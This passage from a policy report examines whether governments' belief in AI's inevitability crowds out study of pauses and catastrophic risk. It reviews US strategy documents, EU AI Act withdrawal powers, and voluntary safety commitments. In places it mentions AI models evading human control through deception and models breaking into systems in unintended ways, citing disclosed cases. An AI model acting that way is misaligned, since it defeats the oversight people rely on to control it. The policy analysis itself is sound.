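The split does not settle the matter, however. Some governments may never have passed a law because they thought AI was inevitable. The missing law would then be one way the assumption affected which risks get studied, and comparing only countries with the same legal position would hide that effect. The table looks the same whether the legal position or the belief came first, and a single snapshot of strategies doesn't show the order.

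The sample is also small. With 60 strategies and 14 mentions of a pause, a gap of at least this size would appear about one time in three if there were no link. The effective sample may be even smaller than 60 because governments copy one another, and twenty strategies based on one template are closer to one observation than to twenty. Faveri and Bhasin found that African strategies follow the African Union's continental strategy very closely, perhaps because governments with few AI specialists use it as a template.

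### A coding scheme that looks for what is missing

A better study would start with its own list of research subjects instead of taking one from the strategies. Coders would score the four inevitability claims (about development, rivals, adoption and timing) separately, since each might discourage research on a different subject. They would also record whether each claim is a prediction or a warning about the consequences of refusing.

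The coders would need to give pause options, catastrophic risk and non-adoption two scores each. One would measure how fully the strategy discusses the topic, from no mention to a passing reference to an analysis with reasons or procedures. The other would record whether the strategy favours the option, rejects it or takes no position. The coders would also search companion documents, such as risk registers, and mark where they found each passage.

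*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) is a good example of how to keep the records reliable. Its dataset has 587 entries for individual provisions. Researchers extracted 116 by hand and used an AI model to help with the other 471, including 98 from translated text. They kept the exact original-language wording beside the English so that others could check every decision. Each AI-assisted entry has a confidence rating, and two researchers had to validate any entry rated low.

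The team revised its codebook through fourteen major versions as it met new cases. That is sensible for describing what governments have done. It would be risky in a test of crowding out, because researchers who can see the results may adjust a definition until the expected pattern appears. Researchers running such a test should revise the codebook on a trial set of strategies, then leave it unchanged while coding the rest. It would also help if separate people coded inevitability language and pause options, and neither group saw the other's scores.

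Rare subjects need a stricter test of whether coders agree. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that two people read 100 strategies and each finds a pause option in five, but only one strategy is on both lists. They agree on 92 strategies, that one and the 91 where neither found a pause option, but two people who each marked five strategies at random would agree about 90.5% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. Here it is (0.92 − 0.905) ÷ (1 − 0.905), or about 0.16 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, so the coders barely agree on what a pause option is.

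### Following governments as their language changes

Faveri and Bhasin report that by 2025 most major economies had updated their AI strategies or were doing so, which lets researchers compare a country's old and new versions. Researchers could look for countries whose inevitability language became stronger in the new version and compare them with similar countries whose language stayed the same. They could then check whether attention to pauses, catastrophic risk and non-adoption changed differently in the two groups, both in the strategies and in the research governments funded afterwards.

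Suppose that in both groups, 4% of public grants for AI policy research go to questions about whether to build or use AI. Several years later, the share is 5% where the language became stronger and 8% where it did not. The second group's four-point rise is an estimate of how much the first group's share would have risen without the stronger language. The first group's share rose by only one point, so the estimated effect is a loss of three points. Researchers who studied only the first group would have seen growing interest and dismissed the worry.

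The estimate is reliable only if the two groups would have followed parallel trends had the language stayed the same. Researchers can check whether the trends were parallel in earlier years, but they can't rule out that something else changed at the same time as the language. An election is the obvious concern, because a new government might rewrite the strategy and cut the research budget for the same reason. The most useful cases would be ones where the wording changed for an incidental reason, such as a new drafting team or a borrowed template, while the government and its priorities stayed the same.

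The documents being compared must also be of the same kind. Antoine and Chalmers placed the United States on their map using its 2025 action plan, and note that its shorter legislative recommendations of March 2026 would have put it elsewhere. A researcher who treated the recommendations as an update of the plan might mistake a difference in document type for a change in the government's outlook.

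Comparing funding across several research subjects would help distinguish crowding out from an ordinary budget cut. Officials who believe AI is inevitable have a reason to drop research on pausing or refusing it, but not research on cyberattacks or loss of control. If spending on all of these fell together, a shortage of money or a general loss of interest in risk would be the more likely explanation. If research on pausing and non-adoption fell while the rest held steady, the inevitability assumption would be a much more plausible cause.

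## How United States strategy documents treat advanced AI and its risks

The American government has published AI strategy documents under Presidents Obama, Trump and Biden, which show how its language changed over ten years. For each document, this section describes what it treats as settled, which risks it names, what research it calls for, and whether anything in it could lead the government to stop a system or slow its development. Some of the documents are advice, some are orders that bind federal agencies, and one is a page of promises from companies, so a difference between two of them doesn't always mean that the government changed its position.

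### General AI in 2016

A committee of the National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across federal departments, published *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* in October 2016. The committee took for granted that AI built for particular tasks would keep improving, and it wanted the government to help. It was much less sure about general AI, its name for artificial general intelligence. It called general AI "notional" and agreed with private-sector experts that nobody would build it for decades at least.

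The committee still described how general AI might go wrong. AI systems might design better and better successors until people could no longer understand or control them. Humans might then be "no longer in control of their destiny at best and extinct at worst".

It concluded that this danger should have little influence on current policy, because the government should adopt almost exactly the same policies in the near to medium term whether or not the fears were justified. Dealing with the security, privacy and safety problems of existing systems, and funding some research on longer-term problems, would prepare the country either way.

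This argument depends on the timetable. A pause option is one of the few policies that a government would want much more if the fears were justified, so the two cases differ more than the committee suggested. In 2016 the committee could fairly have replied that there were decades left to prepare one. But that reply gets weaker every year, and somebody has to notice when it no longer holds. The committee partly provided for this by recommending that federal officials track AI's progress towards a list of milestones and that companies warn the government when they expected to reach one, but it didn't propose any action to take once a milestone was reached.

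In a companion research plan from the same month, the government called for work on AI systems that might rewrite their own software. The topics included ways to check that such a system still served its designers' goals and to confine it during evaluation. Loss of control was therefore on an official research agenda while the government thought the danger was remote and said little about a race.

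### A commission that wanted to win

Leadership had become the theme by February 2019, when President Trump signed an order on "maintaining American leadership" in AI. Congress had already set up the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an independent 15-member body led by Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. Its final report, published in March 2021, is more than 700 pages long.

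In its 2021 final report, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence took competition with China as a given and thought the United States might lose. It wrote that America was "not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era". The commission wanted the armed forces to be ready for AI by 2025, and federal spending on AI research outside defence to double every year until it reached $32 billion in 2026. It also named severe risks, including AI-assisted cyberattacks, engineered pathogens, and autonomous weapons that might escalate a conflict by accident. Its research proposals concentrated on testing systems and making them reliable enough for soldiers and intelligence officers to trust.

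The commissioners gave more general AI only a short passage. They thought advances might come in leaps and bring new risks, and recommended that the government monitor progress and invest in keeping systems aligned with human goals. They did not discuss what the government should do if monitoring showed that alignment was falling behind.

The commissioners gave much more thought to restraint in weapons. They opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons because states had no agreed definition of one, no reliable way to verify compliance, and little reason to expect Russia and China to comply. They also believed that properly tested weapons could be used lawfully. All but the last of these objections would also apply to a pause in AI development, so this is the closest the American documents come to giving reasons for rejecting a pause.

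However, the commissioners did not treat the objections as permanent. They recommended funding research on technical ways to verify future agreements on AI-enabled weapons. They also wanted the government to affirm that only humans could authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and to seek the same commitment from Russia and China. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi jointly affirmed the need for human control over that decision, so the race evidently did not prevent all restraint, at least where neither side had to give up much.

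### The 2023 order and its repeal

President Biden's executive order of October 2023, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), also started from the pace of the technology, which Biden wrote "compels the United States to lead in this moment". But he drew a different conclusion than the commissioners had, and focused the order mainly on governing AI safely.

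The order described severe risks more precisely than any earlier document. It defined a "dual-use foundation model" as a large general-purpose model that could seriously threaten security, for example by making it easier for non-experts to build biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, by enabling powerful cyberattacks, or by evading human control "through means of deception or obfuscation". The order thus treated loss of control as a present concern, seven years after officials had treated it as distant speculation.

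President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers to report to the Commerce Department if they used more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model. Twenty thousand chips that each sustained 10¹⁵ operations a second would take about 58 days to do that many. The threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10²³, for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. The reports had to cover the developer's security measures and the results of red-team tests, in which staff or outsiders try to make a model do something dangerous. The order also commissioned studies of how AI might help people make biological weapons.

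But crossing the threshold triggered only a report. If the tests had shown that a model could guide a novice through making a pathogen, officials would have needed some other legal power to act. The order did lead to limits on the government's own use of AI. Guidance issued in March 2024 told agencies to stop using systems that affected people's safety or rights if those systems did not meet minimum safeguards by December, though officials could grant waivers.

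Trump repealed the order within hours of returning to office in January 2025, according to *Trump killed his own AI order* (O'Brien, 2026). Three days later he signed a replacement that would "reverse harmful Biden Administration AI policies and enhance America's global AI dominance", according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Unveils the Genesis Mission* (2025). The repeal ended the reporting duty and removed the only official definition of a dangerous model that included the ability to escape human control. But the new administration's April 2025 guidance kept a version of the rule on agencies' own use of AI for "high-impact" systems.

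Trump repealed the policy on severe risks on the same day as dozens of Biden's other orders, on subjects unrelated to AI. A new president's wish to undo his predecessor's work therefore explains the timing at least as well as crowding out by his government's commitment to dominance.

### The race and the research in the Action Plan

The Trump administration published its main AI strategy in July 2025. The web page introducing the plan, *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan*, describes a race for "global dominance" in AI. It says the country with the biggest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards and become richer and more secure. The page also predicts that "our Nation will win", while the plan's introduction calls the opportunity "ours to seize, or to lose". The strategy plainly takes the race as given while leaving its outcome open.

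Most of the plan's nearly one hundred federal actions aim to speed up AI by removing regulations, building data centres and exporting American technology. The plan attributes slow adoption partly to distrust and calls for a "try-first" culture in industry.

The same plan calls for research on three problems that matter a great deal for catastrophic risk: interpretability (understanding what happens inside a model), control (keeping a system within limits even if it misbehaves) and robustness (withstanding attempts to confuse or trick it). The plan acknowledges that developers often can't explain why a model produced a particular output. It proposes a programme led by the Pentagon's DARPA, with the National Science Foundation and the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, and a "hackathon" in which academics would look for weaknesses in AI systems. It also recommends giving these subjects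 priority in the next national research plan.

The reason given for studying how models work was that unpredictable systems are hard to use in defence and other work where lives are at stake, so understanding them better would let the government use more of them. A scientist studying the inside of a network would probably run the same experiments for a funder worried about extinction. The funder's motive matters more when the results are bad. An official who funded the work to speed up adoption will probably ask for another method, while one who funded it to learn whether to proceed can use the results to decide against it.

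The plan also recommends that the government test frontier models for their ability to help with cyberattacks and with biological, chemical, nuclear and radiological weapons. Institutions that receive federal research money would also have to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen their orders and customers, so that someone with a dangerous design would have more trouble making it. The plan evidently treats this precaution against a severe risk as compatible with winning a race.

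The plan tells the National Institute of Standards and Technology to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide that organisations use to identify and reduce risks. A company that follows the revised guide would get no prompt to consider those harms. Environmental harm was already among the risks that American documents covered least well.

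The stated purpose was to protect free speech and keep ideology out of AI. The deletion shows that an administration can deliberately and publicly remove subjects from the official list of AI risks, but it does not support the claim that belief in AI's inevitability causes such removals. None of the deleted subjects was among the three at issue here, and the plan kept or added research on the most severe dangers.

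The plan has no provision for halting a model, whatever the tests find, but it would restrain rivals by tightening controls on exports of advanced chips. It suggests enforcing those controls with features that reveal a chip's location. Inspectors checking an agreed pause would want much the same information, so the government may develop part of the equipment for verifying a pause without having considered one.

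### Keeping the states out

By December 2025, several American states had begun to regulate AI. Trump's order that month, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), opens by stating that leadership in AI will bring "national and economic security and dominance across many domains". It told officials to challenge state AI laws in court and draft a federal law to override them. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) describes the aim as protecting innovation from "an inconsistent and costly compliance regime".

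The legislative recommendations followed in March 2026. They asked Congress to stop states from regulating AI development, on the grounds that it crosses state borders and affects national security. They opposed a new federal body to write AI rules. They also covered child safety, copyright, free speech and workers' skills, and asked Congress to ensure that security agencies had enough technical expertise to understand frontier models and plan for any dangers.

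These pages are too short for the omission of catastrophic risk to mean much. The proposal on state law matters more for a pause, because a state legislature is one of the places that could enact a stopping condition without the president's support. The argument for a single national rule is reasonable, since fifty different thresholds would be hard to obey and a company could move its training to the most lenient state. But it would justify a strict rule as well as a loose one. The recommendations would remove the states' power over development without giving any federal agency the power to stop a dangerous model.

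### Thirty days instead of ninety

The US government took up the security risks of advanced models after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model with unusual hacking ability. Trump was due to sign an order on those risks on 21 May 2026, but he cancelled the signing because he disliked the text. O'Brien reports that Trump told reporters "We're leading everybody" and said he did not want to do anything to "get in the way of that lead".

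Trump signed a narrower version of the order on 2 June without a ceremony. It cut the requested period of access to advanced models before their release from 90 days in the draft to a maximum of 30, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* attributes the shorter period to David Sacks, Trump's former AI chief, who still advised him. Some officials had pushed to make access compulsory, but Sacks secured a voluntary scheme.

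Under the White House's signed order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, security agencies develop a classified set of tests for a model's hacking abilities and a threshold above which it counts as a "covered frontier model". A developer can ask whether a model it is still building meets the definition, and the director of the National Security Agency decides. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners". The government and the developer choose these partners together, and might include companies that run critical infrastructure. Because the 30 days come before this limited release, the public may have to wait longer.

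The classified tests cover only cyber capabilities. A model that could help someone make a biological virus but was mediocre at hacking would fall outside the scheme, even though the Action Plan had named both dangers a year earlier. There is a good reason to keep the threshold secret, because attackers might use a published one to choose which models to steal. But secrecy also prevents outside scientists from judging whether the threshold is sensible.

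The order gives the government no power to act on what it finds. Under one clause, nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Congress could still create such a requirement, since the clause limits only what agencies may read into the order. Axios reported that Sacks and Ryan Baasch, a National Economic Council official, pushed for this language. A developer could learn during the 30 days that its model was extremely dangerous and still release it on schedule. The order also doesn't restrict use inside a company, so the developer's own researchers could use the model throughout that period, including to build the next one.

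Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, called the scheme a step in the right direction but worried that the NSA's director could use the broad discretion it grants against companies in dispute with the government, such as Anthropic. The Democratic senator Mark Warner complained that the administration had "belatedly discovered the need to redo something it hastily dismantled". The government did again want to see dangerous models early, but Biden's reporting rule, unlike the new scheme, was compulsory and also covered biology and loss of control.

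The abandoned draft is close to the kind of evidence that would show crowding out, since one version contained a stronger measure, the next did not, and the president explained why he objected. But the reason he gave was the risk of losing a lead. Someone who thought AI's course was fixed would have had no reason to fear that 90 days of testing could change it. The episode is good evidence that the race with China weakened a safety measure. That measure was access for testing, which would have produced knowledge of severe risks, so research suffered indirectly. No one has reported that the draft contained a pause.

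Three days later Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) calls accountability "a central pillar of AI adoption", with commanders and agency heads answerable for meeting their obligations. The safeguards apply to adoption, which the administration presents as already decided.

### A new name and a promise

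On 29 September 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". He had argued at the United Nations that "artificial" made the technology sound fake (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*). He then held a social media poll, in which 65% of more than 50,000 votes favoured "super intelligence" over "superior intelligence".

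The order changes very little in law. The new term covers whatever existing law defines as AI, and older rules, contracts and grants are exempt. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, had 60 days, until 28 November, to draft a new definition for Congress.

The new name may matter more for research. In 2016 federal scientists could write that "super-intelligent" systems were decades away, and readers knew they meant machines beyond human ability. An official commissioning a study of such machines now needs another term, because the old one also covers office chatbots. A search of federal documents for "super intelligence" will return nearly all the new ones, whether or not anyone considered the risk of losing control of AI.

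On the same day, Trump and six technology executives, from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of checks. Each company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, including risks from cyberattacks, biology and chemical weapons. An internal team should check that the monitoring works, and an outside auditor should also assess it. An independent committee of the board should receive reports from the other three layers and make sure the company fixes any problems.

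The first layer covers alignment, which the June order does not mention, and includes a request that companies make sure their models don't break into systems in unintended ways. Three of the signatories had recently disclosed cases where that happened or nearly did. This is evidence that incidents can put a subject back on the government's agenda without changing its commitment to the race.

The checks also begin during training, early enough for a company to abandon a model before finishing it. But the accord as reported includes no test result that would oblige a company to stop. It commits companies to fixing problems without specifying what happens if nobody knows how. According to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' self-policing, while Amodei told reporters that it was only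 "a start". The accord creates no legal requirements, though the signatories accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

Earlier that day Trump had promised not to "stifle" a technology that he says will eclipse the Industrial Revolution. He was describing something close to transformative AI. Ten years earlier, federal scientists had put general AI at least decades away, and the 2016 committee had argued that distant fears need not change present policy. By that reasoning, a much shorter timetable should have reopened the question of whether policy needed to change.

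### Four months for the task force

In early October, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that it was to consult consumers, religious organisations, infrastructure operators and AI companies. Its members disagree about how much oversight AI needs. *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) reports that the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and Trump's chief of staff had quietly encouraged some oversight, while Sacks and Emil Michael, a senior defence official and one of the task force's leaders, were wary of anything that might slow development or reduce competition.

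Scott Kupor, another of its leaders, said that all sides shared the premise that "we need to win". He said Trump's instructions were that nothing should bottleneck innovation and that America must stay ahead while finding a safe path. One reason to avoid legislation, he argued, is that AI changes so fast that rules based on today's knowledge could soon be obsolete and have unintended effects.

That objection is fair against a law that fixes technical limits for years, but weaker against a pause planned in advance, because officials could revise its triggers as tests improved. If knowledge about AI goes out of date within months, the power to act quickly becomes more useful.

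The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle the technology. It asked the president's science advisers for a report on three areas of risk: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and other dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Michael is to build a system for companies to warn the government of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. The leaders told companies they would not tolerate delayed notification or "a failure to take responsibility", but no new laws or rules were discussed at the first meeting, so it is unclear what they would do to a company that ignored them.

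The task force appears to have released no findings or recommendations by early December, when more than two months of its 120 days remained. The Justice Department launched a separate unit with a similar name in November. Bonk (2026), in *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force*, reports that the unit's job is to stop "bad actors at home or abroad" from manipulating the technology, so its focus is misuse by people.

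### What varied and what stayed missing

Setting the documents side by side makes it possible to check whether attention to severe risks fell as talk of a race grew.

| Document | Race or leadership | Loss of human control | Other severe risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 report and research plan | Minor theme | Described, with research topics | Cyber |
| 2021 commission | Central, against China | Brief advice to monitor alignment | Cyber, biological, autonomous weapons |
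| 2023 order | The country must lead | Part of the definition of a dangerous model | Cyber, biological, chemical, nuclear |
| 2025 Action Plan | Central | Research on control, to make AI usable | Cyber, biological, chemical, nuclear |
| June 2026 order | Central | Absent | Cyber |
| September 2026 accord | Central to Trump's case for it | Monitoring of alignment | Cyber, biological, chemical |

The idea of an AI race was central to US strategy documents in 2021, 2025 and 2026, but the range of severe risks that officials chose to study narrowed and then widened again over those years. Cyberattacks appear every time, biological weapons nearly every time, and loss of control only some of the time. The race premise alone can't explain these changes, which also followed elections, alarming incidents and arguments between advisers.

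The pattern suggests that severe risks get attention most reliably when they bear on competition with other countries. A rival could use a hacking tool or a pathogen against the United States, so an official who thinks only about winning still has a reason to study both. Loss of control over AI would hurt even the country that won the race. This risk got its fullest treatment in 2016 and 2023, when the documents put less emphasis on beating China, as would be expected if focusing on the race crowds out attention to it. Two documents are very little evidence, though, and both came from Democratic administrations that differed from Trump's in many other ways.

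None of the documents in the table analyses a pause in AI development in any form, or gives reasons for rejecting one. The commissioners of 2021 argued against a ban on one class of weapons, and the June order disclaims licensing, which is only one way to enforce a pause. Speaker Johnson has argued against a moratorium more fully than any other American leader, but he did so in remarks to reporters.

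The 2016 report's omission of a pause is easy to excuse because the committee expected decades of warning. The report also shows that a strategy can leave out a pause without saying much about a race. That excuse does not apply to documents written in the autumn of 2026, after more than a thousand employees of AI companies had asked the government to help build the tools to slow down. Officials may have considered the request and rejected it in private, but if so, they have published neither their analysis nor an estimate of the danger on which it would depend. The report on model control would be a natural place for both, although the task force that ordered it has instructions not to hinder innovation.

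## Strategies and laws that set conditions for restricting or stopping AI

No American strategy document requires a company to stop building or selling a dangerous model. Elsewhere, governments and companies have made conditional commitments, which are promises to restrict or stop AI if a stated condition occurs, such as a test result above a threshold. A government that assumes AI's advance is inevitable can still commit to stopping a particular system, though a commitment with vague terms may have no effect.

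### What a complete commitment contains

Nuclear regulation provides a good model for laws that set conditions for restricting or stopping AI. Behrens and Özcan compared AI with four older industries in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds* and reported that American nuclear operators must show a risk of reactor failure below 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year. A hundred reactors at that limit would average one failure a century, and France's limit is ten times stricter. An operator that can't meet the limit could lose its licence and have to shut down, but could restart by producing better evidence of safety. The regulator makes these decisions and sends inspectors to check, and the whole arrangement is legally binding.

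A commitment to restrict or stop AI can fail in several ways. If the trigger is "unacceptable risk", the people who made the commitment can decide later what that means. If the commitment requires only a "review", the system may keep running. A company that judges its own product has a financial interest in the result. Without terms for restarting, officials may hesitate to order a halt that could be permanent, or a company may resume the next day. If the commitment has no legal force, the company or government that made it can drop it at any time.

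The effect of slow testing also depends on whether the law lets companies sell a product before it is shown to be safe. A drug company must show that a medicine is safe before selling it, so slow testing keeps the medicine off the market. If companies may sell AI until somebody shows that it is dangerous, any restriction has to wait for the tests while the AI stays on sale.

Behrens and Özcan found that AI companies mostly governed themselves. The companies watched for loosely defined conditions that might lead to a loosely defined response, and no outside body had a mandate to keep checking. The EU's AI Act is the most developed attempt to improve on this.

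### Banned uses and postponed rules in the EU

The AI Act has banned certain manipulative, exploitative and surveillance uses of AI since 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a guide from Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur. Several of the bans are precautionary commitments, meaning promises to restrict a system or use before anyone has proved harm. Legislators chose the banned uses in advance, but officials must still judge case by case whether a product falls under a ban.

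The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act in July to add two bans, which took effect on 2 December 2026. They cover systems that make child sexual abuse material and systems that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The harm came before these bans, as apps that "undress" people in photographs had already spread.

Under the new bans, a company that did not design its image generator for such material breaks the law only if the generator can foreseeably and repeatedly produce it and the company has not installed reasonable safeguards. The company can return to the market by adding such safeguards, so the terms for restarting are unusually clear. The bans do not prevent anyone from developing the underlying ability to make images.

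The same amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems, such as AI that employers use to choose staff. Companies must now comply from 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than planned, or from 2 August 2028 if the AI is part of a regulated product. The legislators explained that technical standards were late and that member states had been slow to set up the necessary authorities. Companies can sell these systems without meeting the rules until the new date, and can continue to do so afterwards with any system already on the market, unless they change its design significantly. The delay therefore permanently enlarges the group of exempt products.

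If the Act had the same default as medicines law, the late standards would have delayed the products, but the EU delayed the restriction instead. A commitment that depends on measurement can therefore lapse when the measurement isn't ready, even if nobody has decided that the risk is acceptable. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) notes that the delay did not cover the most capable general-purpose models.

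### Withdrawing a model from the European market

The Act has separate rules for those models on "systemic risk", its term for harm that the most capable models could spread widely through society. The European Commission presumes such a risk when training a model takes more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the figure in President Biden's 2023 order. The threshold is under review.

Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk* reproduces the legal text, which requires developers of these models to test them, including by attacking them, and to assess and reduce systemic risks from their development, sale and use. The Commission lists loss of control, cyberattacks, and chemical, biological and nuclear incidents among these risks. European law therefore requires companies to analyse some catastrophic risks even if Europe's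 AI strategies leave them out.

If something is wrong, a panel of 60 independent experts can send a formal alert to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. Under *Article 92*, the office can then evaluate the model, with access to its source code if necessary. *Article 93* lets the Commission ask the developer to reduce the risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw or recall it.

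The condition for withdrawal is loosely defined. The Commission may ask a developer to reduce a risk when an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern", but a request for withdrawal only has to meet the general requirement that it be "necessary and appropriate". This lets officials react to a danger that nobody foresaw. But developers can't tell in advance which result would lead to withdrawal from the European market, and outsiders can't tell when the Commission has failed to act.

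Article 93 also has no terms for bringing back a withdrawn model. If, during talks before a formal request, a developer offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the case. A developer that wanted to bring back a withdrawn model would presumably have to negotiate something similar.

The Commission can back a "request" with a fine of up to 3% of the developer's worldwide annual turnover. The July amendment, which postponed the high-risk rules, also strengthened the power to enforce a halt for chatbots and other systems that a company builds on its own model. The AI Office can now impose daily penalties of up to 5% of the company's average daily turnover until it obeys an order.

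The Commission's powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026. *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* calls technical talks with developers the Commission's "first tool of choice" and says that "in one important way, nothing changes in August". No model appears to have been withdrawn since then.

Withdrawal would keep a model from European customers, but the developer could keep training and using it in the United States. The Act also exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. The EU therefore has the least power to stop AI in the areas where governments feel the most pressure to race and are likely to talk most about inevitability.

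### A voluntary code that covers development

As written, the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) goes further than the Act. It describes how developers can show that they comply with Article 55. Signing is voluntary, but most of the relevant developers have signed. Signatories promise to go ahead with developing, selling or using a model only if they find its systemic risks acceptable.

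A developer first sets risk tiers for each danger, such as the ability to guide a novice through a dangerous laboratory procedure. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must lie beyond what the model can do. The developer runs quick tests at set points during training, for example after a certain amount of computing. Before release, it must make a full assessment, which includes modelling how the harm could happen and estimating its probability and severity. It then compares the result with its tiers and leaves a safety margin, because tests may miss some abilities and users may find ways around the safeguards.

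Under the code, if the risk is too high, the developer must hold back, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards and repeat the assessment before proceeding. The code therefore sets conditions for resuming. It is less clear whether it would stop a training run, because the general commitment covers development, but the specific restrictions that follow an unacceptable result apply only to the model's availability on the market.

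Samwald and colleagues also let the developer choose its own tiers and decide what risk is acceptable. The developer reports its reasons to the AI Office, which can investigate. In nuclear power, by contrast, the regulator defines acceptable risk and the operator has to prove that it meets the definition.

The code invokes the precautionary principle for risks that science can't yet fully assess. Under the code, developers should consider current trends in research and adoption when they look for such risks, and they must estimate when they will have a model that reaches a higher tier. Here, the expectation that AI will keep advancing leads directly to more analysis of severe risk, as defenders of planning for AI's arrival would predict.

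### A treaty duty to consider a moratorium

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened a treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. Article 16 requires each party to "assess the need for a moratorium or ban or other appropriate measures" for uses of AI that it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

Unlike most conditional commitments, which require somebody to study a model, this treaty requires a government to study a moratorium. That is much closer to the subject that critics say is neglected when AI is described as inevitable. However, the duty covers particular uses of AI, such as a kind of surveillance, not AI development in general. It applies only if the government itself considers a use incompatible with basic rights, and the government may then conclude that a ban is unnecessary. The treaty also excludes national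 defence and lets governments exempt activities that protect national security.

The treaty is not yet in force. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists 21 signatories, including the United States, Britain and Japan but not China. Only the EU has ratified it, on 15 May 2026. The treaty needs five ratifications, including at least three from member states of the Council of Europe, which the EU is not. It takes effect on the first day of the month following a three-month period after those conditions are met. If the last required ratification came in December 2026, this duty would not apply to anyone until April 2027.

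The EU has declared that it will apply the treaty to private companies through the AI Act. The Act requires the Commission to review the list of banned practices every year. The bans on intimate images and abuse material show that legislators will lengthen the list, at least after visible harm.

### What companies promised at Seoul

Companies made the most strongly worded commitment. In May 2024, at a Seoul summit hosted by Britain and South Korea, 16 AI developers agreed to publish safety frameworks with thresholds for severe risks. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* quotes their central promise to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if safeguards can't keep the risks below the thresholds. Unlike a market withdrawal, this would apply before the model was finished.

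AGORA's copy of the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lists OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Zhipu among the signatories. Chinese and American companies therefore accepted the same stopping condition while their governments described each other as rivals. More organisations had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

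The companies made this promise before all of them had said what their thresholds were. The law firm Freshfields noted that details were due before the next summit, in France in early 2025. Each company would decide when a risk became "intolerable" and could later change that threshold. Such promises can also depend on what competitors do. OpenAI's April 2025 safety framework allowed the company to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, but only after checking that this would not meaningfully increase the overall danger.

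Governments could have limited this freedom by setting common thresholds. The UK government announced that 27 nations at the same summit had agreed to start developing them, including for AI that could help someone build biological or chemical weapons. The agreement did not oblige any government to act once a model crossed a threshold.

### Warnings and growth plans in Britain

Britain's AI strategies contain no stopping condition, although British ministers have described severe risks plainly. In the National AI Strategy of September 2021, the government wrote that it took "seriously" the long-term risk of "non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence", meaning general AI whose aims conflict with people's. It promised to monitor AI's progress and assess long-term risks. The government discussed catastrophic risk even though the strategy was a ten-year plan to make Britain an AI superpower.

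In contrast, the AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025, which the entrepreneur Matt Clifford wrote for the government, mostly makes recommendations about computing power, data, skills and adoption. One of its 50 recommendations would expand public computing capacity for AI research twentyfold by 2030. The plan also recommends that the government support and enlarge its AI safety institute, but says little about loss of control.

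Ministers set up the institute between the two strategies, and in July 2024 the newly elected Labour government said it would seek legislation on the most powerful models.

Severe risk came up again in July 2026, when Yvette Cooper, then foreign secretary, published the essay *Britain's place in the new world order*. Cooper (2026) counted AI as part of a gathering storm, along with climate change, economic coercion and geopolitical instability. GMX's *Foreign Secretary Yvette Cooper warns AI poses 'Hiroshima' threat without global rules* reports that she wanted governments to agree on international rules for AI's development before a catastrophe, and that she drew a comparison with the 1945 bombing of Hiroshima. This is an argument for a precautionary commitment, but an essay does not bind a government to one. Ten weeks earlier Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, had urged the country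 to "seize the opportunity" of AI, according to the UK government (2026).

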